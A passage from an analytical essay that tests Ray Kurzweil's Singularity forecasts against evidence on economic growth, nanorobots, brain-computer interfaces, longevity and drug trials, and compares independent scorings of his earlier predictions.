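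His data predate ChatGPT, so the results describe an economy in which AI hardly mattered. Capital spending on AI, at nearly a trillion dollars a year or about one per cent of world output, should raise the figure for information technology. Productivity is a harder test, because a company can buy chips long before it learns to produce more with them.

Sectors that improve slowly tend to make up a larger share of the economy as others improve. If factories can make televisions for a tenth of the cost but hairdressers work no faster, people will not buy ten times as many televisions, so they will spend a larger share of their money on haircuts and other services. The growth of the whole economy will then depend increasingly on the slow sectors. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

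Quiggin made a similar point in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He argued that people who work with computers see technology racing ahead, while the pace outside that narrow sector has "slowed to a crawl". He republished the review in October 2026, after reading a new debate about AI and economic growth, and added a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away.

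The subtitle already looks dated, given what AI did in mathematics that autumn. The economic argument is better. Quiggin thinks the most relevant part of his review is about Moore's law and the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when a price falls. If the price of computing halves and people buy less than twice as much, they spend less on it in total, and its effect on the economy shrinks.

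Demand for AI has not behaved like that so far. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips roughly tripled between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, while spending on them rose about sixteenfold. Buyers were responding to better AI as well as lower prices, so these figures don't isolate the effect of price. But they do show that demand for computing can grow much faster than its price falls.

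The bottleneck in physical work is harder to dismiss, although AI could weaken it by designing robots that can do this work. That would raise σ and let the economy grow much faster. But the first generations of robots would still have to come from existing factories, mines and power stations. New power stations and chip factories take years to build, so even a very successful robot industry would need much of Kurzweil's sixteen years to become large.

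The 2005 criterion also requires this kind of growth, because spending on chips cannot keep rising at its recent pace for long unless the economy grows explosively. Quiggin observes that believers in the Singularity have an answer to the problem of slow sectors. If people could upload their minds and travel as data, slow cars would not matter, and if they could assemble any product at home from raw atoms, they would not need ships to deliver it. This answer relies on forecasts of two technologies that did not exist in 2026.

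## Merging brains with machines and extending life

The 2024 criterion requires people to merge with machines, so superhuman AI alone would not meet it. Nobody had the technology for such a merger in 2026.

Kurzweil sometimes seems to define merging with AI more loosely. In a 2018 interview with the writer Martin Ford, reprinted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he says that smartphones are already "brain extenders" and that whether a device sits inside the body is "an arbitrary distinction". On that view, anyone who uses a chatbot has begun to merge with AI. But a phone can pass on only as much as its owner can read, hear or type. Kurzweil seems to agree. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, he has described external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI.

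### Nanorobots in the brain

Kurzweil expects nanorobots to make the direct connection. They would enter the brain through its capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels, which pass within about 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of nearly every neuron. They would then exchange signals with the upper layers of the neocortex and relay them to cloud computers that simulate extra layers.

Kurzweil explains the benefit of extending the neocortex into the cloud by pointing to human evolution. About two million years ago, he says, our ancestors' skulls grew, and the additional neocortex let them think more abstractly, which eventually led to language, music and science. The growth had to stop because babies' heads would have become too large for birth. An extension in the cloud has no such limit, so he expects it to keep growing along with computing power.

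Kurzweil calls this method noninvasive because it needs no surgery. Sam Kean disputes that word in *We Are the Borg*, his review of the 2024 book in The American Scholar, because the plan involves billions of robots in the bloodstream.

The table gives Kurzweil's dates for the main steps. They come from his books, his 2005 questions and answers, the Ford interview, an interview in *Reprogramming your Biochemistry for Immortality* (Brown), and *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil* (Kurzweil, 2024), an extract from his 2024 book.

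| Step | Kurzweil's date | When he gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology matures | 2020s | 2005 |
| Programmable nanorobots keep people healthy from inside | About 2026 | About 2006 |
| Simple brain-computer interfaces affect daily life as much as smartphones do | By about 2034 | 2024 |
| Nanorobots connect the neocortex to the cloud | 2030s | 2018 and 2024 |
| People largely overcome disease and ageing with nanorobots | End of the 2030s | 2024 |
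| People extend their minds many millions of times | 2045 | 2024 |
| People can back up their minds | Mid-2040s | 2024 |

Kurzweil has moved medical nanorobots from the 2020s to the 2030s. By the time of Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain?* (2013), he expected cautious versions that "everyone uses" for immunity and memory in the late 2030s. He still expects the full merger in 2045, which leaves about ten years less for the later steps.

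### The dispute over molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler made nanorobots famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build products by guiding molecules into exact positions. They could also build more assemblers, which would make them cheap enough to produce by the billion.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such assemblers could never work. He said that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and a robot would need a finger to control each of them. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would not all fit in the space (the "fat fingers" problem). Some atoms would also stick to a finger and could not be released (the "sticky fingers" problem). He added that one robot placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make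 about 30 grams of anything, so assemblers would be useless unless they could copy themselves.

In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes assemble molecules without them, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel or silicon chips. Drexler said he had in mind something more like a factory, where tiny machines would carry reactive molecules along conveyors and press them together in a dry chamber.

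In his 2005 book, Kurzweil sided with Drexler and cited the chemist Alexander Klibanov, who had shown in 1984 that some enzymes work in solvents other than water. Klibanov's result corrects Smalley on a point of fact, but an enzyme working in a solvent is still far from a factory that builds robots. The US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing would achieve. Twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler of Drexler's kind, though Smalley's argument doesn't prove that it is impossible.

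The dispute may matter less to Kurzweil's date than both sides assumed, because chip factories can already make very small objects. Ten billion devices, each seven micrometres square, would take half a square metre of silicon, or about seven standard wafers. At around $15,000 a wafer, the silicon would cost roughly $100,000 per person. Manufacturers could produce enough silicon for the first users without assemblers, but they do not know how to fit a working robot into a piece that small, or how to make it survive in a brain.

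### Brownian motion, sticky surfaces and water

The physicist Richard Jones makes a more damaging objection in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) and in a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepts that nanomachines are possible, because every living cell is full of them. But he thinks engineers who imagine tiny gears and motors have misjudged the conditions. Water molecules jostle anything that small (Brownian motion), surfaces stick together strongly, and water is so thick at this scale that nothing can coast. Proteins make use of these conditions. The jostling folds them into shape and helps drive their movements, but it would shake or jam a rigid machine.

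Drexler had already answered part of this in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Heat makes a part vibrate by an average distance of

√(kT/s)

where s is the part's stiffness, and k and T mean the same as in the Landauer limit. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, which Drexler thought diamond-like materials could provide, the distance at room temperature is 0.02 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), about a tenth of the width of an atom. A stiff machine could therefore place atoms accurately in a sealed, dry chamber. But a robot in a capillary also has to deal with the blood outside it.

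Size matters a great deal here, and Kurzweil has given two very different sizes. In 2005 he described nanorobots as blood-cell sized, but in an interview that PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes, he calls them "robots the size of molecules". In a time t, Brownian motion carries a sphere of radius r an average distance in any one direction of

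√(2Dt), where D = kT/(6πηr)

and η is the viscosity of the fluid. In blood plasma, a robot as wide as a red blood cell drifts about a third of a micrometre in a second, one-twentieth of its own width. A robot ten nanometres wide drifts nearly nine micrometres, almost 900 times its width, so it could not hold its position beside a neuron without attaching itself to something.

Neither size suits Kurzweil's purpose well. Red blood cells pass through the brain's capillaries in single file, so a robot that size would block the flow if it stopped to record a neuron's signals. It also could not leave the vessel, because the gaps between brain cells are only tens of nanometres wide. A ten-nanometre robot might fit through those gaps if it could get past the blood-brain barrier, the tightly joined cells that line the vessels. But it would be smaller than one transistor on a modern chip, which leaves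 no room for a computer or a radio.

Proteins in the blood coat a foreign surface within minutes, and the immune system attacks much of what they coat, which is a problem for devices of either size. Kurzweil argues that engineers can outdo biology, and cites Robert Freitas's design for "respirocytes", artificial red blood cells that would let a person sit underwater for four hours. Freitas worked out the design in detail, but nobody has made a respirocyte.

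### The nanorobots of 2026

By 2026 researchers had built small devices, each with only a few of the abilities that Kurzweil's nanorobots need. The devices closest to his mechanism came from Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In November 2025 the group reported attaching cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injecting them into the veins of mice. The immune cells carried the devices across the blood-brain barrier to an inflamed area, where the devices, powered by infrared light, stimulated nearby neurons. The devices had no onboard computer and did not send signals out of the brain.

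In December 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced light-powered robots that can swim and that contain a computer and sensors. Each robot measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres and has more than 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell.

Most other medical nanotechnology consists of particles that carry a drug or damage a cell. In Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology* (July 2006), Kurzweil described nanoparticles that entered cancer cells and released toxins. In 2024 *The New Yorker*'s examples of what nanotechnology could do were still puncturing cancer cells and drug-resistant bacteria, according to NextDraft's *The Inside Job*. Such particles are useful, but nobody can program them or use them to read a thought.

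In September 2026, Kurzweil joined Subsense, one of the companies trying to do better. The four-year-old California start-up wants to deliver magnetic nanoparticles to the brain through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic reports that the company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and that the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. aryangovil's *Nanoparticle BCIs* surveys related work by university groups, including "neural dust" and "neurograins".

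The most successful recent molecular engineering has been in proteins, which researchers now design from scratch with AI. This supports Jones's view that nanomachines will be soft and work in water, like those in cells. It also offers Kurzweil some hope, because AI may be able to design protein machines that people would never have found, though it would still need a way to connect them to electronics.

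### Brain-computer interfaces in 2026

Surgeons can already connect a brain to a computer without nanorobots. In September 2026, Oreskovic reported that Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, had implanted chips in roughly a dozen people. The true figure is probably higher, because the company had reported 21 trial participants that January. Its patients have paralysis and use the implant to control a computer by thought. The device has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, which a robot inserts through a hole in the skull.

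Synchron, a competitor, inserts 16 electrodes through the neck into a large vein on the brain's surface. Ten people had received its implant by 2025. The device shows that blood vessels can be a safe route to the brain, as Kurzweil hoped, but from inside a vein it picks up only the combined activity of large groups of neurons. Paradromics planned to begin surgeries in a US trial of a speech implant in the first half of 2026. Worldwide, probably not many more than a hundred people have ever had a long-term implant for controlling a computer. Such devices are still far from the smartphone-like role Kurzweil expects them to have by about 2034.

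These devices have become much faster. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) used predictions about them as an example of foolish extrapolation. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006, so enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 brains would communicate with computers as fast as people speak.

A twentyfold rise in four years is one doubling every eleven months. Normal conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. That is 7,200 bits a minute at six characters to a word, including the space, and eight bits to a character, the conversion used in Nordmann's figures. At the 2002 to 2006 pace, brain-computer interfaces would have matched speech in 2013 and been 200 times faster than speech by 2020. The enthusiasts' date was therefore later than their own trend implied.

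The next table compares their forecast with the best published results, on the same counting rule.

| Year | Method | Bits a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Nordmann's first figure | 2 |
| 2006 | Nordmann's second figure | 40 |
| 2017 | Moving a cursor over a keyboard, 39 characters a minute | About 310 |
| 2020 | *The 2002 to 2006 trend, continued* | *1.4 million* |
| 2021 | Imagining handwriting, 90 characters a minute | 720 |
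| 2023 | Attempting to speak, 78 words a minute | About 3,700 |
| – | Normal conversation, 150 words a minute | 7,200 |

Around 2020 the best brain-computer interface was a tenth as fast as speech, so Nordmann was right to distrust the forecast. But the record doubled every 2.6 years between 2006 and 2023, and at that rate it would reach the speed of speech around 2026. The enthusiasts would then have been wrong by about six years, much less than the tone of his article suggests. Individual volunteers set these records, and the 2023 system got about a quarter of the words wrong.

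Nordmann's other objection was that sending each bit took great concentration, far more than speaking does. Researchers have largely removed that difficulty for speech. The patient tries to talk, and software decodes the commands the brain sends to the lips, tongue and larynx. In 2025 a Stanford team also decoded some sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. But Nordmann thought a true connection to the mind would require much better knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to brain activity. The speech systems avoid that problem by decoding words the person has already chosen.

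The merger Kurzweil predicts requires a connection that contributes to thinking itself, so the number of neurons it reaches is a better measure of progress than typing speed. In 2004 surgeons gave a paralysed man an implant with 96 electrodes, and twenty years later Neuralink's first patient received one with 1,024, which means the number doubled about every six years. The neocortex has about 16 billion neurons. If a useful extension had to reach only one in a hundred of them, with one electrode per neuron, it would need 160 million electrodes. That is another seventeen doublings, which would take until about 2125 at the same rate. To get there by 2045, engineers would have to double the number every thirteen months from now on.

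Two implants are too few to establish a trend, and the figure of one in a hundred is a guess. The brain's ability to adapt may also reduce the number of connections needed. A cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve directly, has about twenty electrodes in place of thousands of sensory cells, yet many deaf people learn to follow speech with it. This is perhaps the best reason for optimism about merging, because the brain might learn to use a connection that engineers only half understand. But the brain evolved to process sound, and no experiment has shown that a person can learn to think with an additional piece of cortex.

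### The moving date for longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil expects the same nanorobots to keep people alive. The 2024 criterion does not require longer lives, but his forecasts about ageing have a longer record than those about nanorobots in the brain, and both depend on medicine.

Kurzweil predicts longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for every year lived. The idea comes from Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing. Michael Bess quotes him in *Appendix C* as saying that treatments need only work "well enough to give us time to make them work better". A 60-year-old would need only enough treatment to reach 80 in good health, not a cure for ageing, because doctors would have better treatments by then.

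Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected this within ten years. The table shows how the date has moved since then.

| Year of the forecast | Expected date | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2011 | 10 |
| 2006 | 2021 | 15 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2018 | About 2028, for the diligent | 10 |
| 2024 | About 2030, for "the most diligent and informed" | 6 |
| 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

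Luu complained that Kurzweil was pushing the date back by more than one year per year. That was true up to 2016, by which time the date had moved back 18 years in 15. Since then it has moved back only three years in ten, so if he keeps to it, we will soon be able to test the forecast. Since 2018 he has also usually limited the forecast to people who take great care of their health, which makes it easier to satisfy.

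Kurzweil's own figures for medical progress do not show it speeding up. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life. By 2024 he put the gain at roughly four months a year, according to a profile titled *Ray Kurzweil*. Even the first figure was generous, since Luu found that US life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year at the time. Worldwide life expectancy was rising by 0.3, mostly because poorer countries were preventing early deaths.

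Progress in the United States then slowed. Life expectancy at birth rose from 77.0 years in 2001 to 79.0 in 2024, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That is about one month per year, and it includes a steep fall and recovery during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Death rates are falling far too slowly to reach escape velocity. An adult's risk of dying within a year rises by about 9 per cent with each year of age, doubling roughly every eight years. To cancel that out, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8 per cent a year indefinitely. The age-adjusted death rate in the United States fell by less than 1 per cent a year between 2001 and 2024.

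The same arithmetic explains why gains get harder. If cures halved every adult's risk of death, people would live only about eight years longer on average. Early in the twentieth century, saving an infant from diphtheria could add sixty years to a life. Saving an 85-year-old from a heart attack adds far fewer, because something else is likely to kill the patient soon.

S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing at the University of Illinois Chicago, and three co-authors looked for this effect in a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. Overall, improvements in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They concluded that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100, and that radical life extension is implausible this century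 unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing.

Kurzweil could accept all of the study's data, because he expects medicine to slow ageing itself. The study describes what happened when doctors treated diseases one at a time, so it cannot rule out a drug that does this. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) quotes his argument that computers will generate millions of possible treatments for each problem and test them all. He expects trials on "simulated humans" by 2030.

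Some researchers are trying to make one. Life Biosciences, a Boston company, planned the first human trial of partial reprogramming in 2026. The treatment uses three genes to return old cells to a younger state, and the company chose to test it on optic nerve damage. NewLimit, another company, says it has a prototype drug that restores youthful function to some human cells. But most longevity work is still in cells, animals or small early trials, as Gefen (2026) points out in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, and much of it targets particular diseases.

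Other optimists give later dates. De Grey thinks the odds will be about even by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050, according to Hopewell (2026) in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*.

### How much could AI shorten medical trials?

Kurzweil's 2032 date leaves little time for trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took 10.5 years on average from the first human trial to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials at the end of 2026 would reach patients in 2037.

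AI has so far saved the most time in drug development before human trials begin. Insilico Medicine used it to find a drug candidate for a fatal lung disease in about 18 months, a step that normally takes several years. The drug then went through human trials at a more ordinary pace. In a 71-patient study published in 2025, patients on the highest dose breathed slightly better after twelve weeks, but the company still needed larger trials.

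Covid-19 vaccines show how fast the steps after design can go when governments and companies try hard. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. A perfect AI designer would have saved two days out of eleven months. The trials were quick because tens of thousands of people volunteered and the virus was spreading fast, so researchers soon had enough infections to compare.

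A trial of a drug against ageing has to wait for much slower events. Suppose the drug cuts deaths by a fifth. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual standard of evidence, a trial with two equal groups must continue until the number of deaths reaches about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630

About 1.5 per cent of 65-year-olds in the United States die each year. The trial would take between four and five years with 10,000 volunteers of that age, and about one year with 50,000. More funding can therefore shorten it considerably, and AI could help by finding volunteers and analysing results as they arrive. Even so, a one-year trial would miss any side effect that takes ten years to appear.

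Simulated patients would avoid the wait for results from human trials if they were accurate enough. Regulators have started to accept simulations for some purposes. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to replace much animal testing of antibody drugs with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue. Kurzweil acknowledges that a simulation might miss relevant facts and pass a dangerous drug as safe, and he also expects "bureaucratic resistance". A more fundamental problem is that researchers can check a simulation's predictions about ageing only by comparing them with people who have aged.

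AI might help more by preventing failures. Only about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, so developers test twelve or thirteen for each success. If better predictions raised the rate to 50 per cent, they would need to test only two. Combining the early trials, recruiting faster and cutting the regulator's review to a few weeks might shorten the time from first human trials to approval from 10.5 years to four or five for an ordinary drug. Even so, a treatment for ageing would have to enter human trials by about 2028 to be on sale in 2032.

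Brain implants also require surgery, and healthy people have less reason than paralysed patients to accept its risks. Cochlear implants went on sale in the United States in 1984 and took nearly forty years to reach a million people worldwide, even though they restore a lost sense. Laser eye surgery spread to tens of millions of people much faster, because it takes minutes and the benefit is immediate. An injection of nanorobots would be more like laser eye surgery if it worked as Kurzweil describes, but nobody knows how to remove billions of robots from a brain the way a surgeon can remove a faulty implant.

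Kurzweil replies that people objected to the plough too, and that they will reach the Singularity through many small steps that each seem harmless. Some people will certainly go ahead before regulators are satisfied. A law Montana passed in 2025 lets licensed clinics offer drugs that have completed only the first stage of human trials. A few rich volunteers could therefore have experimental brain connections years before the public does.

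For ordinary people to have nanorobots by 2045, human trials of a working one would have to start by about 2035 at the usual pace for new drugs, or by about 2040 if AI halved the time. Neuralink took almost eight years from its founding to its first patient. A team that started on nanorobots now and moved equally fast would just meet the 2035 deadline, but it would have to invent the robot first, whereas Neuralink used a kind of electrode that researchers had been putting into brains for decades.

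## How accurate Kurzweil's earlier forecasts have been

Kurzweil has been publishing forecasts since 1990, and many of their dates have now passed. If most of those forecasts came true on time, that would be some reason to trust 2045 even where his argument for it is weak. But estimates of his accuracy range from 7 to 94 per cent, and nearly all of them cover forecasts from the same book.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He wrote these chapters in the present tense and mixed bold claims with safe ones. Anyone scoring the forecasts therefore has to decide where one ends and the next begins, and what counts as correct.

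### The competing scores

Kurzweil's own ratings of his forecasts are the highest. In January 2010 he replied to a blogger who had listed seven of his misses. He said that 89 of his 108 forecasts for 2009 were entirely correct and another 13 would come true within a few years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Together, those make up 94 per cent. By October he had gone through the book again and found 147 forecasts. His *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) marks 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127 forecasts, or 86 per cent, which is the figure his admirers usually quote.

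Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to judge the forecasts for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark these on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in random order and accepted anything that had come true by the end of 2011. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reports that they judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was much harsher, and judged 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give the second group less weight because its assessment was neither blinded nor randomised.

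In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the forecasts for 2019. Thirty-four assessors made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. They marked about 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and half plainly false.

Dan Luu, the engineer who disputed Kurzweil's chart of computer prices, gave Kurzweil's forecasts the lowest score. He checked the list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, which a popular article had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure, and found that 7 per cent were accurate.

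| Who scored the forecasts | What they scored | Right, at least in the main | Wrong, at least in the main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 forecasts for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 forecasts for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| The second volunteer group, 2013 | The same statements | 30% | 57% |
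| Armstrong's 34 assessors, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | About 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given |

Kurzweil's accuracy fell from 42 per cent for his ten-year forecasts to 24 per cent for his twenty-year forecasts, on the same five-point scale. Different people rated the two sets, so the exact size of the drop means little, but we would expect a drop. A forecaster looking ten years ahead can see products that companies are already developing, and Kurzweil ran several such companies himself, but nobody has that kind of inside knowledge about a date forty years away.

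### Why the scores differ so much

Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on how people divide his text into separate forecasts. Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of forecasts for 2009, which he later broke into 172 statements. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50 per cent for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong. Armstrong had earlier treated the passage as a single forecast and marked it false.

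Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong scored ten randomly chosen paragraphs himself and, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. A reader who marked the same ten put Kurzweil's accuracy at between 10 and 20 per cent. The reader thought the scores differed mainly because Armstrong gave credit when most of a paragraph was right, while the reader required every part to be right.

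Simple arithmetic shows how harsh that requirement is. With 172 statements in 63 paragraphs, the average paragraph contains 2.7 claims. If each claim has a 42 per cent chance of being right, and the claims are independent, the chance that a whole paragraph is right is

0.42^2.7 ≈ 0.10

A forecaster who gets 42 per cent of his statements right would therefore get only about one paragraph in ten entirely right, which is close to Luu's 7 per cent. The match is partly luck, because Luu used a different list and claims within a paragraph are not independent. Still, stricter scoring could explain most of the gap between 42 and 7 per cent without any disagreement about what had happened by 2009.

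Forecasts that something will be "common" are equally hard to grade. Kurzweil forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009, and he marks this correct. His evidence includes music players clipped to sleeves, hearing aids and a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. Most people would not call a phone in a jacket pocket embedded in the jacket. One of Armstrong's readers observed that Kurzweil seems to call a thing common once it is on sale, regardless of its price or how few people buy it. He is also generous about what counts as a computer, counting each core of a multi-core processor separately to reach "at least a dozen computers" on or around a typical person.

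Some of Kurzweil's forecasts were near misses. He expected supercomputers to reach 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009, which was then his estimate for one human brain. The fastest machines that year reached between one and two million billion. He marked the forecast "essentially correct" because IBM was building a machine of the required speed for 2012. A critic called the same forecast "wildly, laughably wrong". They were describing the same error, one in years and the other in speed. Supercomputer speed grows so fast that it can be less than a tenth of its forecast value and still reach that value only about three years late.

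Kurzweil defends near misses with a scene from a film he made about the Singularity. In it, a machine fails the Turing test in 2029, so he loses his bet with Mitchell Kapor, and then passes in 2033. He asks whose view of the future would have been right. The question is reasonable, since most of his critics in 2002 did not expect a machine to pass in 2033 either. A four-year delay matters little to whether machines will ever pass, but judging the 2045 date requires knowing how late his forecasts tend to be, which the label "essentially correct" hides. A three-year delay on a ten-year forecast is proportionally the same as a twelve-year delay on a forty-year one.

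The table shows the results for five of the 2009 forecasts under Kurzweil's marking and under two stricter rules. Under both stricter rules, "common" means involving a large share of people or products.

| Forecast for 2009 | Kurzweil's mark | True by the end of 2009? | True by the end of 2011? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations a second | Correct | Yes, counting its graphics chip | Yes |
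| Three-dimensional chips are commonly used | Correct | No, except in a few products such as image sensors | No |
| Supercomputers match the hardware capacity of the brain | Essentially correct | No | No, the fastest had reached half the speed |
| Phones that translate speech are commonly used for many pairs of languages | Essentially correct | No, the first apps had just appeared | Doubtful |
| People create most text by dictation | Partially correct in one chapter, wrong in another | No | No |

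The last row also includes two predictions that Kurzweil made twice and graded differently. He listed dictation under both computers and education. Under computers he marked it partially correct, because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009, but under education he accepted that it was wrong. He also predicted translation twice, once by telephone and once through a listening machine for the deaf that hearing people use too. He cited the iPhone app Jibbigo for both, and marked one "essentially correct" and the other "correct".

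When several forecasts depend on the same development, counting them separately can raise or lower a score. Of the 115 Kurzweil forecasts marked correct, nine are about reading software or reading machines, mostly for people who are blind or dyslexic. In all nine, his main evidence is a product or study from a company that he ran or had founded. He deserves credit for predicting these machines and then helping to build them, but the nine forecasts amount to one success. They are also better evidence of his ability as an inventor than of his ability to foresee what the rest of the world will do. Virtual reality lowered his score for 2019, because a single mistake about how quickly it would spread made a whole group of statements false.

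This also makes the percentages less precise than they look. Statisticians estimate the number of independent tests in a set of related ones as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of statements, m is the size of each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose that the 172 statements come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5. They are then worth only about 57 independent tests. As a measure of Kurzweil's underlying skill, the margin of error around 42 per cent grows from about 7 points to about 13. The group size and correlation are guesses, but any plausible values would make it unwise to argue over a few percentage points.

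Kurzweil also has some grounds to complain about his judges. Volunteers can mark a forecast false because they have never heard of the product that fulfils it, and one of Armstrong's readers admitted nearly doing so. Another reader suggested giving some judges reversed forecasts, such as "cables are not disappearing". If judges agreed with more than half of both versions, the wording would be too vague to test. That check would probably have caught more errors in Kurzweil's favour than against him, but it would have been fairer than relying on each judge's interpretation of the wording.

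### Wording that is easy to defend afterwards

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, thinks the main problem with Kurzweil's forecasts is their vagueness. In IEEE Spectrum he quotes a talk from February 2005 in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Taken literally, that was false. Kurzweil meant that computers would shrink into phones, clothes and other objects, but in that looser sense the forecast had already come true when he made it. Rennie points out that BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, so some of the audience probably had one in their pockets.

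Rennie finds the same pattern throughout the 1999 book, with accurate statements followed immediately by inaccurate ones. Kurzweil was right that people would mainly use portable computers and that these would be much lighter, but in the same passage he predicted high-resolution displays on rings and pins. He was right that schools would use more software, but he also predicted that pupils would talk to their computers while teachers attended mainly to motivation and well-being.

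Kurzweil often answers critics by relying on the exact wording of his forecasts. He forecast that computer displays built into eyeglasses "are also used" in 2009, and he marks this correct because a few military units and hobbyists had them. He points out that he never claimed they would be common. But he did say that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he marks that correct too. Rennie cites a market survey projecting that such chips would have only about 6 per cent of the semiconductor market outside memory even in 2015. Kurzweil defends his mark with a similar 6 per cent projection, which he treats as a sign of how fast the technology was spreading.

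Some of the forecasts would have been very hard to get wrong. Kurzweil wrote that the decade to 2009 would bring continuous economic expansion "despite occasional corrections", a phrase that could cover almost any slump. He marked this forecast correct a year after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, arguing that American output fell in only one year of the ten.

In his formal list of predictions for 2009, Kurzweil said only that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease. Elsewhere in the book, an imaginary woman from the future tells him that these treatments have eliminated most cancers as a major killer, and he replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. Rennie calls this having it both ways, and he seems right, because a reader in 1999 would have expected the stronger claim to come true, but only the modest one had to be scored in 2010.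 Kurzweil marked the modest claim correct because death rates had fallen. He attributes the fall mostly to better scans and drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, and he describes only some of those drugs as early bioengineering.

Kurzweil replies that his critics choose their examples unfairly. He says one commentator listed five false forecasts and only three accurate ones out of 147. His objection is fair, and it also applies to citing the jacket with eighteen pockets. Armstrong's studies avoid this problem because his volunteers assessed the statements in random order or assessed all of them, and they still found an accuracy rate about half the one Kurzweil claims.

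The 2045 forecast has the same weakness, because Kurzweil has defined the Singularity in several ways. Unless people agree on one definition in advance, a reader in 2045 could probably find one that fits what has happened.

### Which kinds of forecast did best

Several readers of these studies think Kurzweil forecasts software better than hardware or biology. One of them, who had graded some of his earlier forecasts, commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 that Kurzweil tends to overestimate how much hardware and biology will change. The reader's examples of his much better software forecasts were speech recognition, machine translation and live captions in glasses, all of which had become practical only in the previous few years.

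In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a prevalent form of computing circuitry, and that most computation would go to massively parallel neural networks and "genetic algorithms", programs that improve by imitating evolution. Chipmakers still use silicon, and genetic algorithms never became central. But neural networks did, and by 2026 the companies that run them were buying so many chips that his forecast about neural networks was arguably true, a few years late. Very few people expected that in 1999, when neural networks were out of fashion.

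Kurzweil's own marks for 2009 point the other way. In his chapters on computers, education and disabilities, he scores 57 forecasts and marks nine of them partially correct or wrong. Seven of the nine concern software that listens, talks or teaches:

- dictation, which he counts twice
- spoken interfaces with animated faces
- students who control their computers mainly by voice and stylus
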